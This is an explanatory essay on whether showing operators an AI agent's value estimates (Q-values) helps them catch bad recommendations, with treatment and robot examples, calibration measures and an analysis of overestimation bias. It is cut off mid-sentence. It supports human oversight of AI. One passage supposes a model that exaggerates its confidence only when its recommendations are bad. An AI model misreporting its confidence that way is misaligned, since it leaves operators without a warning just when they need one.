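# Showing operators an AI agent's own value estimates as a warning of bad recommendations

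## What the operator is shown, and the argument for showing it

Many AI agents compute a value estimate, a number that predicts how well things will turn out. A chess program computes its chance of winning from the current position. A program that recommends hospital treatments may compute a score for each treatment on its list. The agent usually uses this estimate only internally, to make its choice. But developers can also show it to the operator, the person who sees the agent's recommendation and can accept, change or reject it. The argument for showing it is that a low estimate warns operators, which helps them catch more of the agent's bad recommendations.

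### Where the number comes from

Most value estimates come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training programs to make sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that the designers attach to events they want or want to avoid. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. The return, G, is the total reward the agent collects from now on. Designers usually discount later rewards, which means multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

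G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Nobody knows the return in advance, because it depends on chance and on later choices. An agent can learn to predict its average, though, and the prediction comes in two versions:

- V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy.
- Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that.

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. The critic is the part of the agent that produces these estimates.

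After each step, a critic adjusts its prediction V(s) for the previous state s by a small fraction of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. It therefore learns largely from its own predictions about later states, so errors in those predictions can spread back to earlier states.

Q forecasts the outcome if the agent follows its policy after the recommended action. If an operator accepts today's recommendation but intends to overrule tomorrow's, the forecast is for a sequence of actions that won't be taken.

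### A treatment example

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a popular test case for this kind of agent. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained one on the records of 21,189 intensive-care stays. For each four-hour window, it chooses among 30 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and recommends the one with the highest Q-value. The reward is +1 if the patient leaves hospital alive, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every other step.

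Researchers have already shown people an agent's value estimates. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built an interface that displays an agent's expected future rewards to people with no training in the field. One of its uses is HIV drug recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, tested displays for a sepsis agent with 24 intensive-care clinicians. One display was a bar chart of five treatments ranked by Q-value, with colours showing how often clinicians had chosen each treatment for similar patients.

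A smaller version is enough here. Suppose there are four treatments, A to D, with Liu and colleagues' rewards and no discounting. The return is then either +1 or −1, so a treatment with survival probability p has a Q-value of 2p − 1. The bars for one patient read:

| Treatment | Predicted return (Q) | Predicted survival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 82% |
| B | 0.62 | 81% |
| C | 0.40 | 70% |
| D | 0.10 | 55% |

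The agent recommends A. Because it always chooses the action with the tallest bar, V is also 0.64, and the advantage of A is zero. The advantage is zero for every action this agent recommends, so it would be useless as a warning. The heights of the bars and the gaps between them might help.

With discounting, a value no longer converts directly into a probability of survival. Take γ = 0.99 per four-hour step and a patient who is certain to go home after ten days, 60 steps away. The value is 0.99^60, or about 0.55. An operator who read that as an undiscounted value would infer a 23% risk of death when the true risk is zero. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, objects to discounting for this reason and trains a Q-value meant to equal the probability of surviving the stay. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk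 States and Treatments*, drop the discount and give a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. The optimal Q-value with its sign flipped is then the minimum probability of death after a given treatment, because it assumes the best possible care from then on.

### Four numbers that look alike on a screen

A display that reads "A: 82%" could mean at least four things, and people run them together easily.

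The number shown to the operator could be the action's estimated value or the probability with which the policy picks that action. Murphy compares two actions with estimated rewards of 4.90 and 5.10. A policy that mostly takes the better-looking action and explores at random the rest of the time picks it with probability 0.95. A Boltzmann policy, which turns the gap between the estimates into odds, picks it with probability 0.55. When the estimates are 1 and 9, the first policy still picks the better-looking action with probability 0.95, so the same "95%" can accompany a large gap or a very small one. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) adds that a low probability needn't indicate doubt, because an agent may spread its probability over several good actions, whereas an image classifier has one right label to find.

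The probability that an answer is correct, or that a task will succeed, is usually called a confidence score. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a language-model agent for the probability, from 0 to 1, that its current response or action is correct, and compares these estimates with whether the whole task succeeded. Language models also have something like a built-in policy probability. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole output. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) warns against treating this as the chance of success, since a model can give high probability to fluent text that is wrong. Its remedy is a separate function that converts token probabilities into an estimated success rate.

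The last candidate is the uncertainty about any of these. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Liu and colleagues estimate something close to the epistemic kind by recomputing each Q-value on resampled versions of the records. Their display then marks as acceptable every treatment that isn't significantly worse than the top one, instead of showing a single best treatment.

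These numbers can conflict badly. In the earlier example, if the records contain few people who received treatment A, the 95% interval for its value might run from 0.34 to 0.94, while the interval for treatment B, which is common, runs only from 0.58 to 0.66. For a second patient, who is close to death, A might have a value of −0.70 and the other treatments −0.90, all with narrow intervals.

| Number for treatment A | First patient | Second patient |
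|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.64 (82% survival) | −0.70 (15% survival) |
| Probability that the policy picks A | 100% | 100% |
| Probability that A is the best treatment | about 55% | over 99% |
| 95% interval for the value | 0.34 to 0.94 | −0.74 to −0.66 |

The figures for the best treatment assume independent, normally distributed errors. An operator who used low values as a warning would question the second recommendation, which is almost certainly right, and accept the first, which has close to an even chance of being right. The first patient is a realistic case. While building their tool, Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the sepsis agent often gave similar values to several treatments, without strongly favouring one.

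### What a warning has to do

A recommendation is bad if a fully informed operator would replace it with a better available action. This depends on the alternatives and has little to do with how the case ends. The second patient, for example, will probably die even though the recommendation is correct.

This definition can be hard to apply. In sepsis, nobody knows the right treatment for a given patient, even afterwards. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore measured agreement instead of accuracy, comparing participants' choices with the agent's recommendation, the treatment the real patient had received, and the majority choice of senior physicians who saw no AI advice. So researchers cannot count the bad recommendations in this setting, one of the few where people have been shown an agent's Q-values.

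*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. It says that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly requires that the person know what to do and when to do it, and have the power to do it. A warning therefore improves oversight only if it changes the operator's decision in the cases where that decision should change, however interesting or reassuring operators find the display.

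Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put this into mathematics. The value v of a signal is the largest cut in expected loss that a decision-maker could get by using it perfectly. If the human already knows H, then an AI signal A adds only

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

For a value display, H includes the recommendation, which the operator sees anyway. Since the recommendation is the label of the tallest bar, the display can add only the heights of the bars and the gaps between them. Amin and colleagues subtract a behavioural penalty from v(A | H), which is the loss from people using the signal imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than v(A | H), people decide worse with the signal than without it, even though the signal is informative. This can happen when people count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor might see a worrying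 blood test, then see a low bar that the critic computed partly from the same test, and treat them as two separate pieces of bad news.

The gains from a fairly good warning can easily disappear. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 10 are bad. An operator who accepts them all makes 90 right decisions. If a display prompts the operator to override 12 recommendations, of which 6 are bad, the flagged cases are five times as likely to be bad as the average case. But if the operator fixes the 6 bad ones and replaces the 6 good ones with something worse, the total is still 90.

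### The argument in seven premises

The case for showing operators the number goes roughly like this:

1. The number is right on average.
2. It stays right for the action the agent chose.
3. It is lower for bad recommendations than for good ones.
4. Its errors are not the policy's own errors, and it predicts the outcome the operator cares about.
5. The agent reports it honestly.
6. The operator adjusts reliance in the right direction, following the agent less when the number is low.
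7. The operator has something better to do when the number is low.

If all of this holds, showing the number should lead operators to replace bad recommendations and mostly leave good ones alone.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) take the claim apart in a similar way in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. They argue that autonomous systems should report "self-confidence" to their supervisors, and they split it into five factors. One is a forecast of the outcome, which is close to a value estimate. The others are mostly reasons to believe or doubt that forecast: whether the system understood what the user wanted, whether its model of the world is accurate, whether its solution method is good enough for the task, and how it did on similar tasks before. The paper works out detailed methods for only the outcome forecast and the quality of the solution method. Whether the system understood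 the user is arguably what a supervisor would most like to know, but it is among the hardest factors to compute.

The argument requires three things. First, the number must be lower for bad recommendations, since otherwise nothing on the screen separates them from good ones. Liu and colleagues found that mortality fell steadily as the Q-value of the clinicians' treatment rose, which is good evidence that the values track how sick patients are, but much weaker evidence that a low value marks a treatment somebody should change. Second, the operator must respond in the right direction, which is a question for experiments with people. Third, there must be a better option. The second patient's bars are all low, so there is nothing to switch to.

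The argument requires the critic's errors to be at least partly independent of the policy's errors. An agent that recommends the action with the tallest bar will recommend whatever its critic overrates. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which healthier patients receive less treatment and do better, so an agent that lumps them together with sicker patients learns a bias against aggressive treatment. The same bias then makes the bar for mild treatment too tall and leads the agent to recommend mild treatment, so the display gives the operator no warning.

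The value estimate must also measure, at least roughly, something the operator cares about. The running example in Israelsen and colleagues' work is a truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang, with a human dispatcher who can call off the run. The truck's agent loses 100 points per time step, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 on arrival. Ignoring discounts, a certain delivery in six steps has an expected return of 400, the same as a faster route with a 90% chance of delivery in four steps and a 10% chance of capture after four. A dispatcher might feel very differently about the two. The choice of rewards also has visible effects in medicine. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for short-term improvement, the share of clinicians' actions that their agent rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%.

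How much the agent's honesty matters depends on where the number comes from. If software copies the critic's output straight to the screen, the agent has little opportunity to misreport it. A language model that states its confidence in words has more opportunity, because training shapes what it says. Steady exaggeration would do limited harm, since operators could learn to correct for it, but if the model exaggerated only when its recommendations were bad, operators would get no warning of them.

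The remaining property is accuracy on average, both overall and for the chosen action. Strictly speaking, the argument doesn't require it, because adding 0.3 to every bar would leave their order unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) makes this point about agents, whose choices are no worse if all their values are too high by the same amount. Accuracy on average is also not enough. A screen that showed the hospital's overall survival rate for every patient would be right on average but would never warn the operator of a bad recommendation.

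But operators will often need the scale to be right, partly because a warning usually involves a threshold. Fatemi and colleagues flag a treatment when its value falls below a fixed line, and they note that overestimated values lead to fewer false alarms and more missed dangers. Nanayakkara's experiment on 18,472 sepsis patients shows how serious this problem can be. With ordinary end-of-stay rewards and values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the median value for dying patients in their last 24 hours was above 0.75. Such an agent might still rank the treatments correctly, as Nanayakkara points out, but an operator waiting for a low value would have waited too long.

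The other reason is that the better option may not be on the chart. Suppose a surgeon offers an operation the agent knows nothing about, with an estimated 75% chance of survival. Treatment A's bar translates to 82%, so the operator stays with A. If the bars run ten points too high, A's true figure is 72% and the operator has chosen wrongly, even though the agent ranked its own four treatments correctly.

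## Calibration: whether predicted returns match what happens

In the surgeon example, the operator chose wrongly because treatment A's bar was ten points too high, which is a failure of calibration. A number is calibrated if it matches the average outcome of all the cases that received it, so about 82% of the patients shown as "82%" should survive.

### Calibration of a probability

Suppose an agent predicts a 90% chance of survival for five patients and a 60% chance for five others, with these results:

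| Predicted survival | Patients | Survivors | Observed survival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the predicted rate on the horizontal axis against the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. This agent's points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), both lie below it, so its predictions are too high.

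*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual summary measures, both of which are better when lower. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by the number of cases in each. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. In the first group, each survivor adds 0.1² = 0.01 and the one death adds 0.9² = 0.81. The average over all ten patients is 0.225.

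The Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = average of (predicted − observed rate)² + average of observed rate × (1 − observed rate)

0.225 = 0.025 + 0.200

The first part is calibration error. The second is refinement error, which would remain even if the agent showed the true rate for each group. Refinement error is small only when the score sorts patients into groups whose outcomes are nearly certain.

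An agent that predicted 60% for all ten patients would have an expected calibration error of zero, since six of the ten survived. But its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the original agent's 0.225, and no relabelling of its predictions could improve it. If a developer relabelled the original agent's predictions, changing every "90%" to 80% and every "60%" to 40%, its score would fall to 0.20.

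Ten cases are far too few to test calibration. With five patients in a group, the observed rate can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would show a gap of at least ten points. With 100 patients, chance would still typically move the observed rate by about three points.

### From probabilities to returns

A predicted return is calibrated if, among all the states where the critic predicts v, the average return under the agent's policy is v:

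E[G | V(S) = v] = v

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, this is the same definition as before. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the policy's value function has the lowest expected Brier score of any predictor in such a task, so in principle a perfect critic is also a perfectly calibrated predictor of success. But checking a real critic is much harder than checking a classifier against labels.

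One reason is that outcomes arrive late. A patient who stays ten days passes through 60 four-hour windows, each with its own prediction, but has only one outcome, discharge or death, to compare with all 60. A single return is also a noisy measure of a state's value. For tasks that end in success or failure, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) therefore averages the returns of several independent continuations from the same state. A simulator makes this possible for robots, but clinicians can't return a patient to an earlier state and repeat the treatment from there.

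The records also usually come from a policy other than the agent's. Hospital records, for example, show what happened when clinicians chose the treatments. If clinicians chose the agent's preferred treatment half the time, independently in each window, only about one stay in a thousand would match the agent for ten windows in a row, or roughly 20 of the 21,189 stays in the sepsis data.

A critic's training target includes its own later predictions (bootstrapping), so a developer who checks the critic against that target may find close agreement even if the critic predicts actual returns poorly. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a language-model critic explained almost all the variance in its bootstrapped target, but this didn't mean that it predicted the observed return accurately.

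### Bellman calibration

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only single steps from the records. Take all the states to which the critic gives the same value. For each one, add the reward R from the next step to the discounted value that the critic gives to the next state, S′. The critic is Bellman calibrated if the average of these sums equals the original value:

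v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

The average covers what would happen if the agent's policy chose the action. With no discounting and no reward until discharge or death, a group of patients valued at 0.64 passes the check if their values four hours later average 0.64. If the later values average 0.50 and are correct, the critic overestimated the group's value.

The true value function always passes the calibration test because it satisfies the Bellman equation, v(s) = E[R + γv(S′)], in every state, and therefore also on average over any group of states.

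A poor critic can pass too, because errors within a group cancel. Suppose the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the critic gives 0.80 to two equally common kinds of patient who are one step from the end. The first kind always survives, and the second survives 60% of the time. The average is 0.80, so the group passes. Suppose also that γ = 0.99, and that the critic gives 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79 to patients one step earlier who will all become the second kind. These patients pass as well, because 0.79 matches the critic's discounted estimate for their next state, but their true value is 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59. An operator would see a bar 20 points too high for each of them.

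Comparing the predictions with true returns would catch this error. Van der Laan and Kallus call agreement between the two "strong Bellman calibration". They set this stricter property aside as impractical because estimating a group's average true return is typically no easier than learning the value function.

Their first theorem shows how much a good result on the weaker check guarantees. It bounds the value error, which is the root-mean-square gap between the critic's values and the true ones:

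value error ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (calibration error + refinement error)

Calibration error is now the root-mean-square gap between v(S) and the average one-step target for its group. Refinement error is the error that would remain if each predicted value were the best possible number for the states that share it. In the example, no single number is right both for the patients who always survive and for those who survive 60% of the time. The factor C, which measures coverage, equals 1 if following the policy leaves the mix of states unchanged and is large if the policy leads to states that are rare in the data.

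At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. It comes from adding up a one-step error ε that recurs at every later step:

ε + 0.99ε + 0.99²ε + … = 100ε

An error of 0.005 per step, which would be hard to notice on a chart, can therefore become an error of 0.5 in the value, a quarter of the scale when returns run from −1 to +1. This is the worst case, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but it makes the guarantee quite weak. No value on that scale can be wrong by more than 2, so even with perfect coverage the bound is uninformative once calibration and refinement error add up to more than 0.02. At γ = 0.9 the limit would be 0.2.

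### Recalibrating a finished critic

A developer can correct the scale of a critic without retraining it. The histogram version of van der Laan and Kallus's method works like this:

1. Keep the critic fixed and collect transitions that were not in its training data, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state.
2. Sort the states by predicted value and divide them into bins.
3. For each transition, compute the target, which is R plus γ times the current value of the next state.
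4. Give every state in a bin the average target of that bin.
5. Return to step 3 with the new values, and repeat until they settle.

The method needs repeated rounds because changing the values also changes the targets. The remaining error is multiplied by γ each round, so at γ = 0.99 halving the error takes 69 rounds, though each round only computes averages. If the records come from another policy, the method adjusts the targets by reweighting the records and combining them with a model of what each action leads to. The adjusted averages are right if either the weights or the model is right.

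Wide bins hide differences between the critic's predictions, while narrow bins contain too few transitions to average reliably. The analysis suggests setting the number of bins to about the cube root of the number of transitions, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 transitions and 100 for a million.

The isotonic version sets the groups from the data. It fits the best curve that never falls as the predicted value rises, merging neighbouring predictions where the higher one has a lower average target. For example, if states at 0.60 have an average target of 0.50, and an equal number of states at 0.62 have an average target of 0.40, both get 0.45. The groups can change from one round to the next, so the proof of the bound on value error no longer applies. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore recommend a hybrid that runs the isotonic fit once, keeps its flat stretches as bins, and then runs the histogram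 version on them.

The same procedure works for Q-values. On an operator's display, an isotonic correction would change the heights of the bars without reversing their order, so no other treatment could rank above treatment A. But it could create a tie if, for example, the display had shown A at 0.64 and B at 0.62 and the correction moved both to 0.63.

To see how much recalibration helps, van der Laan and Kallus ran simulations in which they could compute the true values. The isotonic version reduced the errors by these amounts:

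| Why the critic's scale was wrong | Squared value error | Bellman calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards changed after training | −37% | −8% |
| Simple critic, wrong slope and offset | −27% | −24% |
| Training stopped after four rounds | −22% | −26% |
| Simple critic, curved distortion | −8% | −46% |

The correction for changed rewards needed only 100 recent transitions, which is encouraging for anyone with an outdated critic. But in the last row, the calibration error nearly halves while the values become only slightly more accurate.

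The method helped less on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The hybrid version cut the Bellman calibration error of a well-trained critic by 21%, but the error in the predicted overall return of eleven policies fell by only 2%. The plain isotonic correction could make calibration worse.

Recalibration uses only the critic's score, so it makes the same correction for every case with that score and can't add information about how those cases differ. If a critic gives healthier and sicker patients the same score, recalibration can at best change that score to the group's average return.

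Recalibration also can't fix values for situations that are missing from the data. If clinicians almost never gave treatment A to patients like this one, there are too few outcomes to correct the value shown for A. When coverage is thin, van der Laan and Kallus suggest recalibrating Q on the state–action pairs that appear in the records. The calibration guarantee then covers the actions clinicians took, but the operator is looking at the action the agent recommends, which clinicians may rarely take. That action's value is also likely to be too high because the agent picked the highest estimate.

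### How far critics are from realised returns

Recent measurements vary enormously, and they don't all measure the same thing.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested predictions of success for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One dataset, from a real Franka robot arm, has 13 pick-and-place tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, so always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On tasks that the predictors had not trained on, a score taken directly from the policy's action probabilities got 0.323 and a learned failure detector from earlier work got 0.288, both worse than always predicting 50%. The same detector improved to 0.215 when the researchers trained it by bootstrapping, which trains each prediction towards the next one and only the last towards the final outcome, although bootstrapping also makes critics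 harder to check.

For another model, on simulated tasks, the action-probability score's result was 0.899, where 1 is the worst possible. Part of the trouble with such scores is that some actions don't affect whether the task succeeds. For example, if a policy learned from people who opened and closed an empty gripper at random, its probabilities will show great uncertainty about those irrelevant movements.

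*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest errors. It examines TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model of the world and uses a value estimate for everything after that. It compares these estimates with the average discounted return over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple simulated hopper and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746% too high on one task and 2,159% too high on another, which is more than 22 times the true value.

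Lin and colleagues attribute the overestimates to a mismatch between two policies. The critic estimates the return of a learned policy, but the planner chooses the actions during training, so the robot rarely visits the states that the critic overrates and the errors are not corrected. The planner generally does better than the learned policy, so the estimates would look somewhat less inflated when compared with the returns the robot actually collects. Still, showing them to an operator as a forecast would be badly misleading.

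A critic can be wrong about the size of returns and still rank situations fairly well. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) describes a critic that guides an automated search for trading programs. On 23,040 states held out from training, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the realised returns but explained only 19% of their variance. Average outcomes rose from the lowest fifth of predictions to the highest, but the top fifth did worse than predicted.

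Critics' predictions can also be far too low. In *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning*, Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos (2026) restored saved states of four simulated walking robots, ran the policy from each state and compared the return with the critic's prediction. Their own method lowers the critic's targets during training. Its critics almost never overestimated the return, but on three of the four robots they had the largest average gap between prediction and return of the five methods tested. On one of those three, a four-legged robot called Ant, the method still had the highest return, 7,170 against 6,090 for the runner-up.

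Roditis and colleagues note that a constant offset, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged, could produce this pattern. But large gaps don't indicate quality, because on another robot several methods had both smaller gaps and higher returns. With a fixed warning threshold, critics like these would cause frequent false alarms no matter how well the robot walked.

Physical robots are harder to test, because nobody can restore a saved state. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a robot arm on five tasks while a person stood ready to take over. It compares a standard critic with one trained on lower targets for stretches of poor movement before a takeover. The table gives the average of each critic's value minus the realised return on those stretches. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

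| Task | Standard critic | Lowered critic |
|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insert a block | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Pick up a banana | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Move an aubergine to a plate | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Move a part between pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 |

The adjustment lowered the critic's estimates too far, and on four of the five tasks they were further from the realised return than the standard critic's. The robot's average success rate still rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, though the new method also trained the policy directly on the person's corrections.

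These errors are smaller than most of those from simulation, but the comparison favours the standard critic. All the returns come from episodes that succeeded after a person stepped in, so they are probably higher than the robot would have achieved alone. The standard critic would look more optimistic, and the lowered critic less pessimistic, if they were compared with the robot's unaided returns. The same problem affects any check of a critic against records of supervised work, because when an operator catches a bad recommendation and the case ends well, the recorded outcome appears to confirm the agent's high value estimate.

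## Overestimation: why the number for the chosen action is too high

The agent recommends the action with the highest value estimate. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the critic's estimate is too high. The number shown to the operator for the recommended action therefore tends to be too high, even if the critic's errors average zero for each action.

### The bias in a single choice

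Suppose an agent chooses among n actions with true values q₁, …, qₙ. Its estimate for action i is Q̂ᵢ = qᵢ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ is zero on average. Let b be the action that is truly best. The highest estimate can't be lower than b's own estimate:

maxᵢ Q̂ᵢ ≥ q_b + ε_b

On average ε_b is zero, so

E[maxᵢ Q̂ᵢ] ≥ q_b = maxᵢ qᵢ

The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best true value. The action with that estimate may be worse than b, and then the estimate is even further above the action's true value.

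Suppose a sepsis agent chooses among 25 treatments, a realistic number, and all of them are truly worth 50 points. Suppose also that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 25 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.97, so the top estimate averages about 50 + 10 × 1.97, or roughly 70. The 25 estimates together still average 50, so a developer who checked all of them would find no bias. But the operator sees an estimate for the recommended treatment that is about 20 points too high and about 4 points above the runner-up's, although the two treatments are equally good.

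Real critics usually compute all their estimates with one network, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Any error that all the estimates share doesn't affect which action is chosen, so if the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the top estimate would be about 14 points too high instead of 20.

The top estimate can be too high even without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if m actions are equally good, and the errors add up to zero but have an average square of C, the top estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example this minimum is only 2 points, and it occurs when the estimate for one treatment is far too low and the other 24 are slightly too high. They also fitted curves to exact samples of the true values for ten equally good actions. The highest curve lay above the true values almost everywhere, and the errors were larger where the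 samples were far apart. Curves flexible enough to pass through every sample were less accurate between the samples, so a more powerful network won't fix the problem by itself.

### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens when people choose between projects or investments. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if all the estimates are unbiased. They suggest this may be one reason decision makers are sceptical of formal analyses.

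One of their examples has three options with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. A mistake in the simulation made most of the published disappointments too small. The corrected figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
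|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The bias is largest when the options are close in value compared with the size of the errors. Picking the wrong option then loses little value, but the inflated number can still mislead an operator who compares it with something outside the chart. In the surgeon example, treatment A's ten extra points could have come entirely from the agent picking the tallest bar.

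The inflation is also greater for bad recommendations than for good ones. Suppose two treatments are truly worth 60 and 50, and the agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The agent recommends the worse treatment when the errors favour it by more than 10 points, which happens 24% of the time. In those cases, the bar for the worse treatment averages 59, which is 9 points too high. When the agent recommends the better treatment, its bar averages 63, which is 3 points too high. Operators therefore see an average difference of about 4 points between good and bad recommendations, although the true difference is 10.

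### How the error spreads to earlier states

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias as a reason why agents fail to learn. They studied Q-learning, which moves the estimate for each action towards a target:

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, so it is too high on average. Updating the previous state's value towards this target raises it, and the raised value is then used in the target for the state before that. If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, a single update adds an average overestimate of γε(n − 1)/(n + 1), where γ is the discount factor. Thrun and Schwartz expected the effect to be strong in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and weak in games with few good moves.

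Even small errors can make Q-learning fail on long paths. In their worst-case analysis of a 60-step route with five actions per step and a reward of 1 at the goal, it should fail unless ε is below about 0.0094. In one of their robot simulations, learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. An operator could recognise such a value as impossible, but a smaller overestimate would look plausible.

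*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrates overestimation with roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave the table for a payoff of $0. Every bet leads back to the same table, so the target for each bet includes the highest current estimate multiplied by the discount factor, 0.95. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, they were still around $9.60.

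A chart of these estimates would show 170 tall bars of nearly equal height next to a zero for walking away, which is the best action. The estimates for the other actions are inflated despite plentiful data, and their close agreement might even reassure an operator. The estimate for walking away isn't inflated because that action ends the game, so its value isn't learned from later estimates.

### Two estimators

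Van Hasselt's remedy separates picking an action from valuing it:

1. Keep two value functions, Q_A and Q_B, and choose one of them at random to learn from each new experience.
2. If the choice is Q_A, find the action a* that Q_A rates highest in the next state.
3. Move Q_A(s, a) towards r + γQ_B(s′, a*), which uses the other function's estimate for a*.
4. If the choice is Q_B, do the same with the roles swapped.

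Q_B learned from different experiences, so its error for a* is unrelated to the error that may have led Q_A to pick a*. For a single choice with unbiased estimates, van Hasselt proves that Q_B's estimate for the action Q_A picked is correct on average. Because that action is sometimes not the best one, the estimate underestimates the best available value on average. But an operator needs to know the value of the recommended action, not of the best one.

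Van Hasselt's agent acts on the average of Q_A and Q_B. A display that showed the highest of those averages could lose the benefit of keeping two functions, because it would again show the maximum of a set of uncertain numbers. A developer could avoid this by using one function to choose the action and displaying the other's estimate of its value, but the agent would then choose using only half its experience.

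The method is also harder to apply to neural networks. In tests on Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, a network trained by Q-learning, consistently overestimated its returns, and that its scores fell when the overestimation began. Their correction, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the same network as the second estimator, but the two copies are too similar for their errors to be independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns it achieved on 57 games and found overestimation in 56 of them.

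Nagarajan and colleagues then trained two value functions that share most of a network but learn from different samples. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved play in 47. Making the two functions more independent lowered the estimates further but didn't improve play. Two entirely separate networks often underestimated values and scored 23% above Double DQN overall, compared with 31% for the shared network. On a subset of 11 games, giving each function of the shared network its own store of experience brought the average bias closer to zero, but the agent played slightly worse. A developer might still accept slightly worse play to make the displayed estimates more accurate.

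### The lower of two critics

A robot's actions are often continuous, such as the force on each joint, so the agent can't list them and take the maximum. Instead it trains a policy to produce actions that the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that under some basic assumptions this creates the same bias, because the policy moves towards whatever the critic overrates. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and gives both a target based on the lower estimate for the policy's next action a′:

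r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Using the lower of two critics' estimates may make the values too low, which Fujimoto and colleagues call "far preferable" to making them too high. The policy is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so overestimates feed back into training more than underestimates do.

The argument for preferring low estimates applies to choosing actions, not to displaying values to operators. If two critics estimate the value of one action with independent errors of standard deviation 10, the lower estimate is 5.6 points too low on average. If the standard deviation is 20, it is 11.3 points too low. A low bar on the display could therefore mean that the action is poor or only that the critics' estimates of its value are uncertain.

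The choice of a displayed action complicates this further. Here are four ways to use one or two critics on the 25 treatments that are all truly worth 50:

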